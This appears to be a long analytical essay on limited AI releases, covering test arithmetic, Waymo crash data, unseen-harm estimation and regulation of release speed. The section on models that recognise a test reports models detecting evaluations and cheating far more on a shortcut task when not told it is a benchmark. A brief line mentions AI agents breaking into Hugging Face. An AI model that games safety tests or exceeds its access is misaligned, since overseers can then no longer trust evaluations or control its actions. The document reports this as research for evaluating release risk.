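Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. Releasing a good model gains 10, and releasing a bad one loses 100. Releasing the new model therefore has an expected value of 9 − 10 = −1, so the developer should hold it back and get 0. Now suppose a free trial would catch 80% of bad models and never raise a false alarm. Releasing the model only if it passes has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7, so the trial's value of information is 7.

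If the developer could run more trials, each of which independently catches 80% of the bad models that are left, their value would fall quickly:

| Trials passed before release | Chance that the model is still bad | Expected value of the plan | Added by the last trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 (no release) | – |
| 1 | 2.2% | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.44% | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 8.92 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 8.98 | 0.06 |

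If each trial causes a loss of 0.5 through delay, staff time and harm to the people taking part, the developer should run two and stop. There is still about a 1 in 230 chance that the model is bad, and the developer accepts it because reducing the risk further would cause more loss than it prevents.

Evidence has no value if it can't change the decision. A trial that caught only 5% of bad models would leave the expected value of releasing at −0.5, so the developer would hold the model back whatever the result. In this example, a single trial has to catch more than 10% of bad models to have any value. Small releases with poor monitoring may look responsible but catch too few bad models to affect the decision.

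Judging trials one at a time can be a mistake, however. If a bad model would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the expected value of releasing is −191 after one passed trial and −31 after two, so neither would change the decision. It rises to +1 after three and almost 8.7 after five. A developer who asked only whether the next trial was worth running would never begin, even though a series of five would be well worth it.

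The right number of trials also depends on how many people will use the model. If it will reach a hundred times as many people, the gains and losses are a hundred times as large, but a trial with the same number of participants costs about the same. With the original odds and stakes per person, the developer should then run five trials instead of two. If a successor will soon replace the model, fewer trials are enough.

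These calculations assume that each trial catches faults the others miss. Repeating a safety test will mostly miss the same faults, so a different method is usually more useful than a repeat. The calculations also need a prior and an estimate of how bad the worst outcome would be, and the developer of a new kind of model lacks both. Still, to attempt them the developer has to name a result that would change the decision, and a trial with no such result isn't exploration.

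### What 271 million miles have settled

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five areas, which is close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance. The human rates come from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas. They leave out freeways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash regardless of who was at fault. Because about a third of human injury crashes never reach the police, it also raises the human rate for injuries of any kind, but not the rate for serious ones. These are approximate totals, worked out from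 the reductions it reports:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | 437 | 80 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| The same, in Atlanta only | 1.9 | 0 |

Waymo's cars have driven enough on city streets to show that they have fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They had three such crashes in 271 million miles, and the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about a seventh of the human rate. The comparison can't adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, but it's hard to see how these flaws could account for an observed rate 95% below the human one.

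An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

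The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. *Rise of the machines* also warns that classifying the reports by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had a 15% chance of doing equally well over so short a distance. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo's three most serious crashes could have involved anywhere from zero to three deaths. The national rate is also a poor standard for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

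With so few deaths, the result can depend on which ones count. EVwire describes a crash in Dallas in which an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of a Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 miles an hour. He struck the side of the Waymo and later died. Waymo's method would count a crash like this, while Bishop and colleagues would count only mishaps that the self-driving system caused.

A good average can also hide particular faults. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Waymo stopped using freeways the same month. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, in The Next Web, reports another recall in June, after the cars had driven into freeway construction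 zones 13 times. In November the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars over school-bus violations, although an earlier recall had already dealt with how the cars behave around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The 13 construction-zone incidents barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles, but each is strong evidence against a claim that the cars recognise construction zones.

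Waymo itself uses a safety case, rather than the crash record, to decide before release whether a new version of its software is safe enough. It then uses the record to check whether this process works. This is close to what Koopman recommends, though Waymo is judging its own safety case.

More miles are useful as evidence where they could change a decision. Suppose a regulator stopped Waymo from doubling its fleet until its cars had driven another 275 million miles without causing a death. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 16 months. Waymo estimates that a fleet driving that much prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days, so the extra cars could have prevented about 60 such crashes during the delay. Given Waymo's record on serious injuries, the extra miles would be unlikely to reverse the decision to expand on city streets. On freeways, where Waymo has driven little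 and has already found a serious fault, much less evidence could change what it ought to do.

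## Harms a limited release may not reveal

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because everybody knows in advance what a crash is. An AI model may also cause harms that nobody has listed yet. Counting known harms can't identify these, but a developer can use past incidents to estimate roughly how likely a new kind of harm is.

### The chance of meeting something new

Suppose a developer has received 200 incident reports and sorted them by kind. Some kinds, such as invented legal citations, appear dozens of times, but 12 of the reports are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, puts the chance that the next report will be of a new kind at

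$$\frac{s}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%,$$

where *s* is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of reports.

This works because the next report is in much the same position as any one of the 200 reports compared with the other 199. For 12 of the 200, no other report is of the same kind, so 6% of the reports would have surprised someone who had read all the rest.

With so few reports, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/*n* for *n* reports. The typical error is therefore up to 5.5 percentage points with 200 reports and about half a point with 20,000.

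The estimate also doesn't measure how bad a new kind of harm would be, and it depends on how the developer sorts the reports. If wrong doses of insulin and wrong doses of a blood thinner count as different kinds, more reports will be the only one of their kind and the estimate will rise. Even biologists find it hard to decide whether two things are of the same kind. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a study in which experts comparing two pictures of bumblebees could correctly tell whether the pictures showed the same species only 60% of the time.

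Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the estimate to software beta tests to gauge the chance that a new user will run into a fault nobody met during the test. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but the figure from a single test can be too low, as it was in 43% of runs in their simulation with 20 equally common faults and 50 encounters.

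They recommend automatically recording every encounter with a fault instead of relying on the reports people file. Most faults get only one report, however many users they affect, so common faults look like isolated ones. Databases of AI incidents built from news stories probably have the same problem, since news outlets are unlikely to cover repeated cases of a familiar failure.

### Residual risk

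Böhme uses the same reasoning for fuzzing, in which one program feeds random inputs to a second program to see whether the second one breaks. He compares this to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest and asking how many species are left to find. Each input is an insect, and each path an input takes through the code is a species.

Residual risk is the chance that the next input will expose a bug when none has so far. With no bugs to count, Böhme counts the paths through the program that only one input has taken, and uses them to estimate the chance that the next input will take a new path. An input that exposes a hidden bug will normally also take a new path, so this estimate serves as an upper limit on the chance of a new bug. If 50 paths were each taken by only one of a million inputs, the limit is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000.

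An AI developer that has seen no incidents could estimate the chance of a new kind of use from the kinds it has seen only once. If 1% of conversations so far were the only example of their kind of use, the next conversation has about a 1% chance of involving a use the developer has never seen. This limits the risk of a new harm only if new harms come from new uses, but a familiar use can also cause harm with a different person. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a machine-learning system has met too rarely to handle reliably.

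The calculation assumes that the search stays the same, but many fuzzers adapt. They keep any input that reached new code and try variations on it, so they get better at reaching more. In one of Böhme's runs, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after almost six hours, and then the fuzzer suddenly found many more. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for adaptive fuzzers. An engineer who trusted these estimates might stop a test orders of magnitude too early.

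People who want to misuse a model also build on methods that have already worked, so an estimate of 6% from the first month of a release may be too low for the sixth month.

Discoveries that come in clusters can lead developers to overestimate the chance of finding something new. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), one rare input reaches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. Counting each piece separately would put that chance at more than 1,000%. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that found something no other input found, which gives 3%. Similarly, if an AI agent leaks data, sends spam and deletes files in a single incident, the developer should count one surprise instead of three.

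### Different people and different uses

Good–Turing estimates, the rule of three and confidence horizons all treat a large release as a small one repeated many times. This is often wrong, partly because early users differ from later ones. Developers may choose early users because they trust them, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing, and even volunteers are rarely typical users.

Suppose that programmers sent 180 of the 200 reports above, including 4 of the 12 unique ones, and everyone else sent 20, including the other 8 unique ones. The chance that the next report is of a new kind is then about 2% if it comes from a programmer and 40% if it comes from anyone else. If people other than programmers send 80% of the reports after general release, the overall chance rises from 6% to about 32%.

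*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests how well conversations from one unusual group predict a model's behaviour in general use. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to chatbots and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models write replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in the replies with the rates in real use.

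On average, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three, which is quite good for old data from volunteers. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of behaviour most closely connected with agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks. WildChat contains hardly any such conversations. The comparison can't separate the effect of who the volunteers were from the effect of two or three years of change.

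Attackers change their behaviour too. Suppose each attempt to get around a safeguard has a 1 in 10 million chance of success. If people make 10,000 attempts during a limited release, there is a 0.1% chance that at least one succeeds. If they make 10 million after general release, the chance is 63%. Whoever succeeds may then tell others how to do it, and most of those people's attempts will succeed. The rate of harm measured during the limited release, though correct at the time, would no longer apply.

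### Harms that need many users or a long time

Some harms exist only when much of a society uses the same model. Suppose hiring managers wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and so does an AI model that screens applications. Managers at different companies make their mistakes independently, but the model makes the same mistake about the same person everywhere. For a good applicant who applies to five employers, the chance of five wrong rejections depends on how many employers use the model:

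| Share of employers using the model | Wrong rejections at each employer | Good applicants whom all five reject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 500 in 100,000 |
| All | 10% | 10,000 in 100,000 |

An employer that tried the model would see no change, because its error rate would still be 10%. Even an exact count of applicants rejected five times would reveal very little while only a tenth of employers used the model.

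Other harms take a long time to appear. A million people who use a model for two weeks produce as much total use as 40,000 people who use it for fifty weeks, and the formulas for trouble-free use give the same result for both. But only the longer record could reveal a harm that takes six months to develop, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### Better tools for the same model

A model can also become more capable after its release without being changed. In 2024, researchers at Princeton introduced SWE-agent, software that lets a language model search, edit and test files much as a programmer would. GPT-4 Turbo fixed about 12% of the real software bugs in a standard benchmark when it used SWE-agent, compared with about 1% when it had to write each fix in one attempt.

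This was a useful improvement, but better tools can strengthen a dangerous ability in the same way. A limited release shows what people can do with a model using the tools available at the time. If the developer has published the weights, people can keep combining the model with better tools for years.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good results may not carry over to real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 15 open models, the internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use gets predictably stronger with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a signal in all six models it covered. Using the signal to tell a test prompt from a real-use prompt gave the right answer more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for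 guessing.

Researchers have also measured how often particular models recognise tests. *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?* gives a figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Apollo Research, an AI safety lab. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives one for Claude Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reports a result from Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, and cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

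| Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | How often the model said it was in a test, in certain safety tests | About a third |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Test transcripts with internal signs that the model suspected a test | 29% |
| Kimi K2.6 (June 2026) | Score for recognising tests | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Test transcripts in which such a suspicion seemed to affect a choice | 43% |

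The measures differ, so these figures can't be ranked. But on the measure that gave 43% for Mythos 5.2, three earlier Claude models scored between 32% and 36%. Within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

Reading what a model writes isn't a reliable way to detect whether it suspects a test. In the tests of Mythos Preview, signs of this suspicion appeared in the model's writing in 0.8% of its turns and only internally in another 6.5%, so a reader would have missed about eight in nine of these cases.

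It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried a task in which a model could cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, but on this task an openly labelled test would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold.

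Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't correct for this by adjusting every test result by the same amount.

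A limited release has one advantage over laboratory testing, which is that most real conversations aren't tests. But early customers often run their own tests, as Anthropic reports they did with Claude Fable 5, so a model's early record may contain an unusually large share of conversations that look like tests.

### Forecasting from a small sample

If a large release differs from a small one only in size, a developer can forecast some of the harms that the small one won't reveal. A model may refuse the same request thousands of times and then answer it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular harmful behaviour. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for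 the answer to appear.

They then use the riskiest requests to forecast even riskier ones. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, their method assumes that for large *n*

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}.$$

The constants *C* and *k* come from the ten riskiest requests in the test. For example, suppose that *Q* is 10⁻⁸ for one request in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for one in 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method expects it to fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

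| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces the harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A developer who only watched for harmful answers would almost certainly see none in the first 1,000 requests and learn nothing about this trend.

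Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Such forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to set a precise harm budget.

The method accounts for the number of requests but not for changes in what people request. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new applications. Researchers must also specify the behaviour they want to measure, so the method can't forecast a harm that nobody has thought of.

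### Replaying real conversations

A test made from real conversations is harder for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as it did in real use.

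The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some forbidden content changed by at least half between models. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12, while OpenAI's usual difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool as if it were a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

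Replays deal fairly well with models that recognise tests. They also reduce the problem of unusual early users, because the conversations come from the general public. But they can't show a harm that builds up over months or a use that people discover only after the new model's release.

### Randomising whole groups

To test for harms that appear only when many people use a model, a developer can randomise whole towns, schools or job markets instead of individuals. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues used this approach in France to study a programme that helped young graduates find work. They varied the share of eligible jobseekers offered help in each area, from none to all. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but partly at the expense of jobseekers who weren't offered it. Comparing individuals within one area would have overstated the programme's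 benefit, because the losses of those not offered help would have widened the gap between the two groups.

An experiment on AI hiring tools could work the same way, with no employers using the model in some regions, half in others and all in the rest. Based on the figures in the hiring example, the regions with full use would have a problem that was almost invisible at 10% use.

These experiments need many groups, because people in the same group resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in pupils' test scores lies between schools, then 100 schools with 500 pupils each give only about as much information as 1,000 pupils assigned individually. Adding schools helps much more than adding pupils to each school.

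Such an experiment can also reveal slow harms if some groups go without the model for long enough. This may be hard to arrange when developers replace their models every few months. The experiment also can't isolate harms that spread across the internet.

### Choosing a more varied early group

The problem of unrepresentative early users is easier to fix, because a developer can choose a more varied group instead of a larger one. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100 people with a particular mental illness, and harms nobody else. If 10 of the 10,000 early users have the illness, the release has about a 10% chance of harming at least one of them. Doubling the number of early users raises that chance to only 18%. Including 500 people with the illness among the original 10,000 raises it to more than 99%.

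But that would deliberately expose the people most likely to suffer. They would have to know the risk and agree to it, and someone would have to monitor them closely enough to step in early. For a severe harm, it would be better to start with simulated conversations.

A limited release can also vary how people use the model. The developer can pay skilled testers to attack the model's safeguards for months and share their discoveries with each other, as criminals would. This gives some warning of how attackers will learn. The developer can also give the testers the best agent software available, but they can't test with tools that don't exist yet, so the developer has to repeat the tests when better tools appear.

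## Who decides and who bears the risk

A developer running a limited release chooses how many people to expose and when to stop, but other people may bear most of the harm. The best choice for the developer can therefore be much riskier than the best choice for society, as in the breakdown model. Developers may also think harm is less likely than outsiders do, perhaps because optimists are the most willing to build such models. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies both problems together.

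### How large the first release should be

Their model has two periods. In the first, the developer sells its AI model to everyone or to a limited group, and a larger group is more likely to produce information about harm. In the second, the developer uses whatever it has learned to choose between full release and withdrawal.

Let *u* be what the model is worth to a user and *N* the number of people in society. The developer's own exposure, χ, is 0 if the harm never touches the developer and 1 if it suffers as much as any other person. If *h*_D and *h*_S are the developer's and society's estimates of the harm that each user does to each person, then skipping the limited release is the better choice when

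$$\chi\, h_D \le u \ \text{ (for the developer)}, \qquad (N+\chi)\, h_S \le u \ \text{ (for society)}.$$

In a country of a million people, society counts the harm a million times and the developer counts it once at most.

Suppose a model is worth $100 per period to each user, and the developer can charge the full amount. If the model is harmful, each user also causes $500 of damage to other people. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 40%, so it expects $200 of damage per user, twice the benefit. Releasing the model to everyone would certainly reveal whether it is harmful. Releasing it to a smaller share of people reveals this with a probability equal to the square root of the share, so a release to 9% of people has a 30% chance of revealing it.

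If the two periods count equally, society does best when the model is first released to 9% of the population. That release loses an expected $9 per member of the population in the first period, but it has an 18% chance of producing good news, in which case everyone gains $100 in the second period. The developer makes $100 from every user and pays for none of the damage, so it releases the model to everyone at once.

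A small first release is best here because a few users reveal a lot about the harms relative to their number. In Gans's model, by contrast, the chance of discovering harm rises in direct proportion to exposure, and when a release can be reversed, the best choice is to release to everyone or to no one.

The gap between the developer's interests and society's grows if users overlook harm to themselves. People who notice that a chatbot is weakening their memory will pay less for it, which gives the developer a reason to care about the harm. The developer loses that reason if users don't notice, because the price stays high.

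### Charging for the damage

Economists usually propose making the developer pay for the damage it causes, through a tax or the courts. This works if the developer shares the regulator's beliefs. The developer then expects to pay $200 per user, faces the same calculation as society and releases the model to 9% of people.

A developer that puts the probability of harm at 10% expects to pay only $50 per user, so it still releases the model to everyone. If it is wrong, it will have to pay in full, but only after the damage has happened.

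The regulator could instead charge its own estimate, $200, in advance. The optimistic developer would no longer release the model to everyone, but it would run too large a test because it is 90% sure that the second period will be profitable. To correct this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes. Asking wouldn't help, since developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are in order to pay less.

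| Policy | First release if the developer's estimate is 40% | If its estimate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | Everyone |
| Charge for the damage that occurs | 9% | Everyone |
| Charge in advance for the damage the regulator expects | 9% | 20% |
| Required test, then a decision on approval | 9% | 9% |

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend the policy in the last row. The regulator caps the first release at 9%, then looks at the results and either approves the model or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the example wants to sell at least as much as the cap allows.

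Required testing also works when companies can't pay for the damage. A developer with only its revenue of $100 per user can't pay $500. Even a developer that agrees with the regulator then expects to pay only $40 per user, so it releases the model to everyone. Insurance could cover the rest, but major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

### Whose estimate counts

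This case for required testing values every outcome using the regulator's estimate of the probability of harm. If the developer's estimate of 10% is right, releasing the model at once is worth $140 per head over the two periods, and the required test is worth about $32. If the regulator's 40% is right, releasing at once loses $40 per head and the test gains $9. In this example, requiring the test does better only when the probability of harm is above about 31%, so its value depends on the regulator's judgement.

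The two-period structure also makes the rule look harsher than it would be in practice. The test on 9% of people has a 70% chance of revealing nothing, in which case the regulator has to order a withdrawal because no time remains. A real regulator could order another test.

For an irreversible release, Guerreiro and colleagues drop the test and have the regulator allow or forbid the release based on its expected harm. They model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so nothing learned in the first period can improve the outcome. That conclusion seems premature, since a partial release was often best in Gans's irreversible case.

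The paper presents Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of its theory. It reports that many people at early presentations found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. Glasswing is a weak example, however, because its main purpose was to give defenders a head start. It does show that a developer will sometimes restrict a release when no law requires it. In the paper's model, an unregulated developer does this only if it expects to bear enough of the harm, which might include damage to its reputation.

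Regulators call a limited trial under supervision a sandbox. Britain's financial regulator introduced the idea in 2015 to let companies test new products on a few customers, and more than 50 regulators have since copied it. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Companies generally choose whether to apply to a sandbox, but the theory requires a test that the most optimistic developer can't avoid.

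### When the company learns in private

In that model everyone sees the results of the first release. In practice the developer can read its own logs, but the regulator may not see them. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator that doesn't know what the company will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything. The two start with the same beliefs, but the company learns privately as it expands the technology. The company is also keener to expand than the regulator, because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the benefit.

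The regulator looks for the policy that gives the best result in the worst case, across every way the company might learn. That policy is a fixed fee and a hard quota on scale, with no extra charge for expanding below the quota.

Suppose the company and society each gain 10 from the next expansion if the technology is safe, but the company loses 20 and society loses 100 if it is dangerous. The company will want to expand as long as it puts the probability of danger below about 33%, while society would want it to stop at about 9%. Any probability high enough to stop the company is therefore high enough that society would want it to stop, so the regulator has no reason to interfere when the company holds back. This would no longer hold under a heavy tax on each expansion, because the company might then give up on a technology that society would want it to pursue.

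The quota is for the cases in between. A company that puts the probability of danger at 20% will carry on, although society would stop on the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. It can last a long time because, when disasters are rare, each month without one makes the company slightly more confident, and that may be just enough to justify the next, larger expansion. With no regulation, or with a tax that rises only in proportion to scale, society's expected loss can grow without limit in the worst case. A tax that rose steeply enough would also protect society, and a quota is the extreme version of such a tax.

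If the regulator learns too, it should adjust the quota as its own beliefs change. The company's confidence isn't a reason to raise the quota. A regulator without the expertise to learn would therefore leave the quota unchanged, even if the company knows the technology is safe.

### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (June 2026) adds the possibility of learning about harms by waiting, as well as from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives from both sources. For an AI model, the cap might be a million users in the first month and four million in the second, and the regulator could cancel the increase if the first month goes badly.

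The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the release itself with only its own information. A company that knows nothing more will expand up to the cap, so the result is the same as if the regulator had run the release. A company that goes slower must have seen something worrying or expect to learn something worth waiting for. Society has more to lose than the company, so it gains from the delay as well. On average, the outcome is therefore at least as good as under direct control by the regulator. No other policy can guarantee a better one, because the company might have no extra information.

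A regulator would also keep to the speed limit. A regulator that threatens a permanent ban may later not want to impose it, and a company that foresees this will act accordingly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy that both has the best guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to replace it partway through.

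These results need strong assumptions:

- Expansion is irreversible. This fits published weights and the spread of dangerous knowledge better than it fits a hosted chatbot. If the regulator can undo an expansion, part of the argument for going slowly disappears, though late reports of harm are still a reason for it.
- The company always wants to expand at least as much as society does. A company that fears lawsuits more than it values the benefits to its users might be too slow, and a cap can't hurry it.
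- The regulator's own starting beliefs are sound. The guarantee covers surprises about what the company knows or wants, but it doesn't protect anyone from a regulator that badly misjudges the danger.
- The regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how it would do this, where the limits should be and who should set them.

Enforcement is probably the hardest of these for AI. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends rules that regulators keep updating, but warns that companies may find ways around them. For instance, a cap on the number of users would not stop a company from running millions of extra agents for its own staff. The paper therefore advises regulators to prepare for harms they fail to prevent.

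In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They don't say that AI companies need a speed limit yet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month.

### Competition and the regulator's information

A regulator without its own evidence has to rely on what companies tell it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows that when it does, more competition can leave the regulator less informed.

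In their model, the companies know how good each other's products would be and the regulator doesn't. A newcomer earns nothing unless the regulator approves the new technology, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, whatever the effect on society. The regulator therefore learns very little from its recommendation. An established company's support is more credible because it has an existing business to lose, but it supports approval only if it expects to win the new market. Its chance of having the best product is 50% against one equally capable rival and 10% against nine.

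As more companies enter, the best product probably improves, but the regulator receives credible recommendations less often. If the regulator cares mainly about avoiding harm, the chance of approval falls towards zero. Extra developers reduce the evidence here because it consists of what companies choose to say, whereas in the breakdown model they added evidence, setting aside free-riding.

Callander and Li use FM radio as a historical example. In the 1930s RCA, the leading radio company, told the American regulator that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. Nobody could test these claims at the time, and the regulator's restrictions held FM back for well over a decade.

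The model applies to innovations that are hard to reverse and nobody can test on a small scale. A small trial, where possible, gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on who is lobbying, which strengthens the case for requiring one.

Companies also lobby over the rules. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

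### People who never agreed

All of these models add up benefits and harms across society, which can justify exposing people to a great deal of risk. In the example with $100 of benefit and $500 of damage, society should run a small test even if the AI model is 90% likely to be harmful. The best first release would then go to about 0.02% of people. In a country of 300 million, that means 60,000 users and an expected $28 million of damage to other people, none of whom agreed to the test.

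Medical researchers need each participant's consent. AI developers mostly rely on terms of service, which few users read, and bystanders don't sign anything. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police learned only afterwards about the tests that affected them.

Companies experimented on their users before chatbots existed. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed what almost 700,000 users saw in order to test whether emotions spread between friends. It treated their acceptance of its data policy as consent. The study caused an outcry when it was published two years later.

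Asking everyone isn't a realistic alternative. One refusal could block a technology that affects a whole society, and nobody can inform people about harms that nobody has thought of. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel therefore proposed a different standard in 2016. He regards the introduction of any technology with which people have little experience as an experiment on society, and he lists sixteen conditions for judging whether it is acceptable. These are some of the most relevant, with how they apply to a typical hosted AI model:

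| Condition | A typical release |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | True of some harms, but laboratory tests could reveal others |
| Someone monitors the risks and is able and willing to stop | Partly, since logs show conversations but rarely injuries |
| The release grows deliberately, to limit harm and improve learning | Sometimes, though the GPT-4o update reached everyone in two days |
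| The people affected know about the experiment | Users know roughly what they are using, bystanders often know nothing |
| They can influence it and withdraw from it | Users can leave, bystanders can't |
| Vulnerable people stay out of it or get extra protection | Depends on the developer |
| Harm is reversible, or the victims receive compensation | Victims may have to go to court |

Van de Poel also asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body, which is his main substitute for individual consent. But that body may not represent everyone the model could harm. An American agency could approve a model that is then used to defraud people in Kenya, who have no vote on the decision.

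The conditions can also conflict, and the list doesn't settle which should take priority. Better monitoring may mean reading more private conversations. Keeping vulnerable people out of an early release protects them for the moment but hides any harm that only they would suffer.

Strict conditions for experiments may also discourage developers from running them. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everybody. If a developer needs permission for a careful trial but not for an ordinary launch, it has a reason to skip the trial. Van de Poel's framework addresses this well by counting the launch itself as an experiment, whether or not anybody measures the results. A launch to everyone without measurement exposes more people than a trial and produces less evidence, so it should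 be harder to justify.

### Three bills in Congress

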